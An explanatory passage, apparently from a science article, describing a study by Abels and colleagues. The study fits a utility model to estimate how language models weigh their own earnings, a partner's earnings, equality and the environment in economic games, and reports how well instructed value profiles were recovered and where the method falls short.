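m·[(1 − a)·X + a·Y] − q·|X − Y| + e·E

Here X is the model's earnings, Y is its partner's, and E is the effect on the environment. The weights m, q and e apply to earnings, equality and the environment, and a is the share of the earnings weight that goes to the partner. The sizes of m, q and e add up to 1. To give e a clear scale, the researchers set the range of E relative to the range of the players' earnings.

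The varied payoffs work like the farmer's menus. Suppose that giving up a token in the last round lowers the model's payoff by 0.5 overall, raises its partner's by 0.75, and affects nothing else. The model should give only if a is at least 0.40, and the threshold falls to 0.25 if its partner would gain 1.5 instead. The researchers estimated the weights together with the noise and with tendencies such as planning only one step ahead or repeating the last move.

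Without instructions about what to value, all three models had an a close to zero in every game. Their partners still did fairly well in the collective-risk and common-pool games, because contributing enough to prevent a loss protects both players, and taking too much from a shared resource lowers one's own returns. The environment could benefit for similar reasons even when its weight was close to zero. Someone who ranked the models' values by outcomes could easily have concluded that the models cared about their partners and the environment.

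In a separate set of one-off choices, the models seemed instead to value their partner's earnings about as much as their own and to put more weight on the environment. These tests also varied the amounts at stake, so better measurement doesn't guarantee that one set of weights will fit every setting.

Abels and colleagues then told the models what to value, using 23 profiles with known target weights. The estimated weights correlated with the targets at 0.87 to 0.92 in the games. They separated extreme profiles well but not moderate ones. For example, targets of 0.33 and 0.50 for earnings gave average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. When the models were told to care only about the environment, its estimated weight was 0.985 in the collective-risk game but 0.423 in the common-pool game. Either the models followed the instructions less closely in the common-pool game, or the method gave inaccurate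 estimates there.

The fitted models predicted choices in new scenarios better than the assumption that each language model pursued its target weights perfectly. Fits from one game also usually predicted choices in another at least as well as that assumption did. This is good evidence that the estimates capture something stable across the games. But the researchers caution that their method can't uniquely separate preferences from imperfect decision-making, since a low contribution could reflect little concern for the partner or a failure to think ahead. They also used only one wording for each game, so they don't know how much different wording would change the weights.
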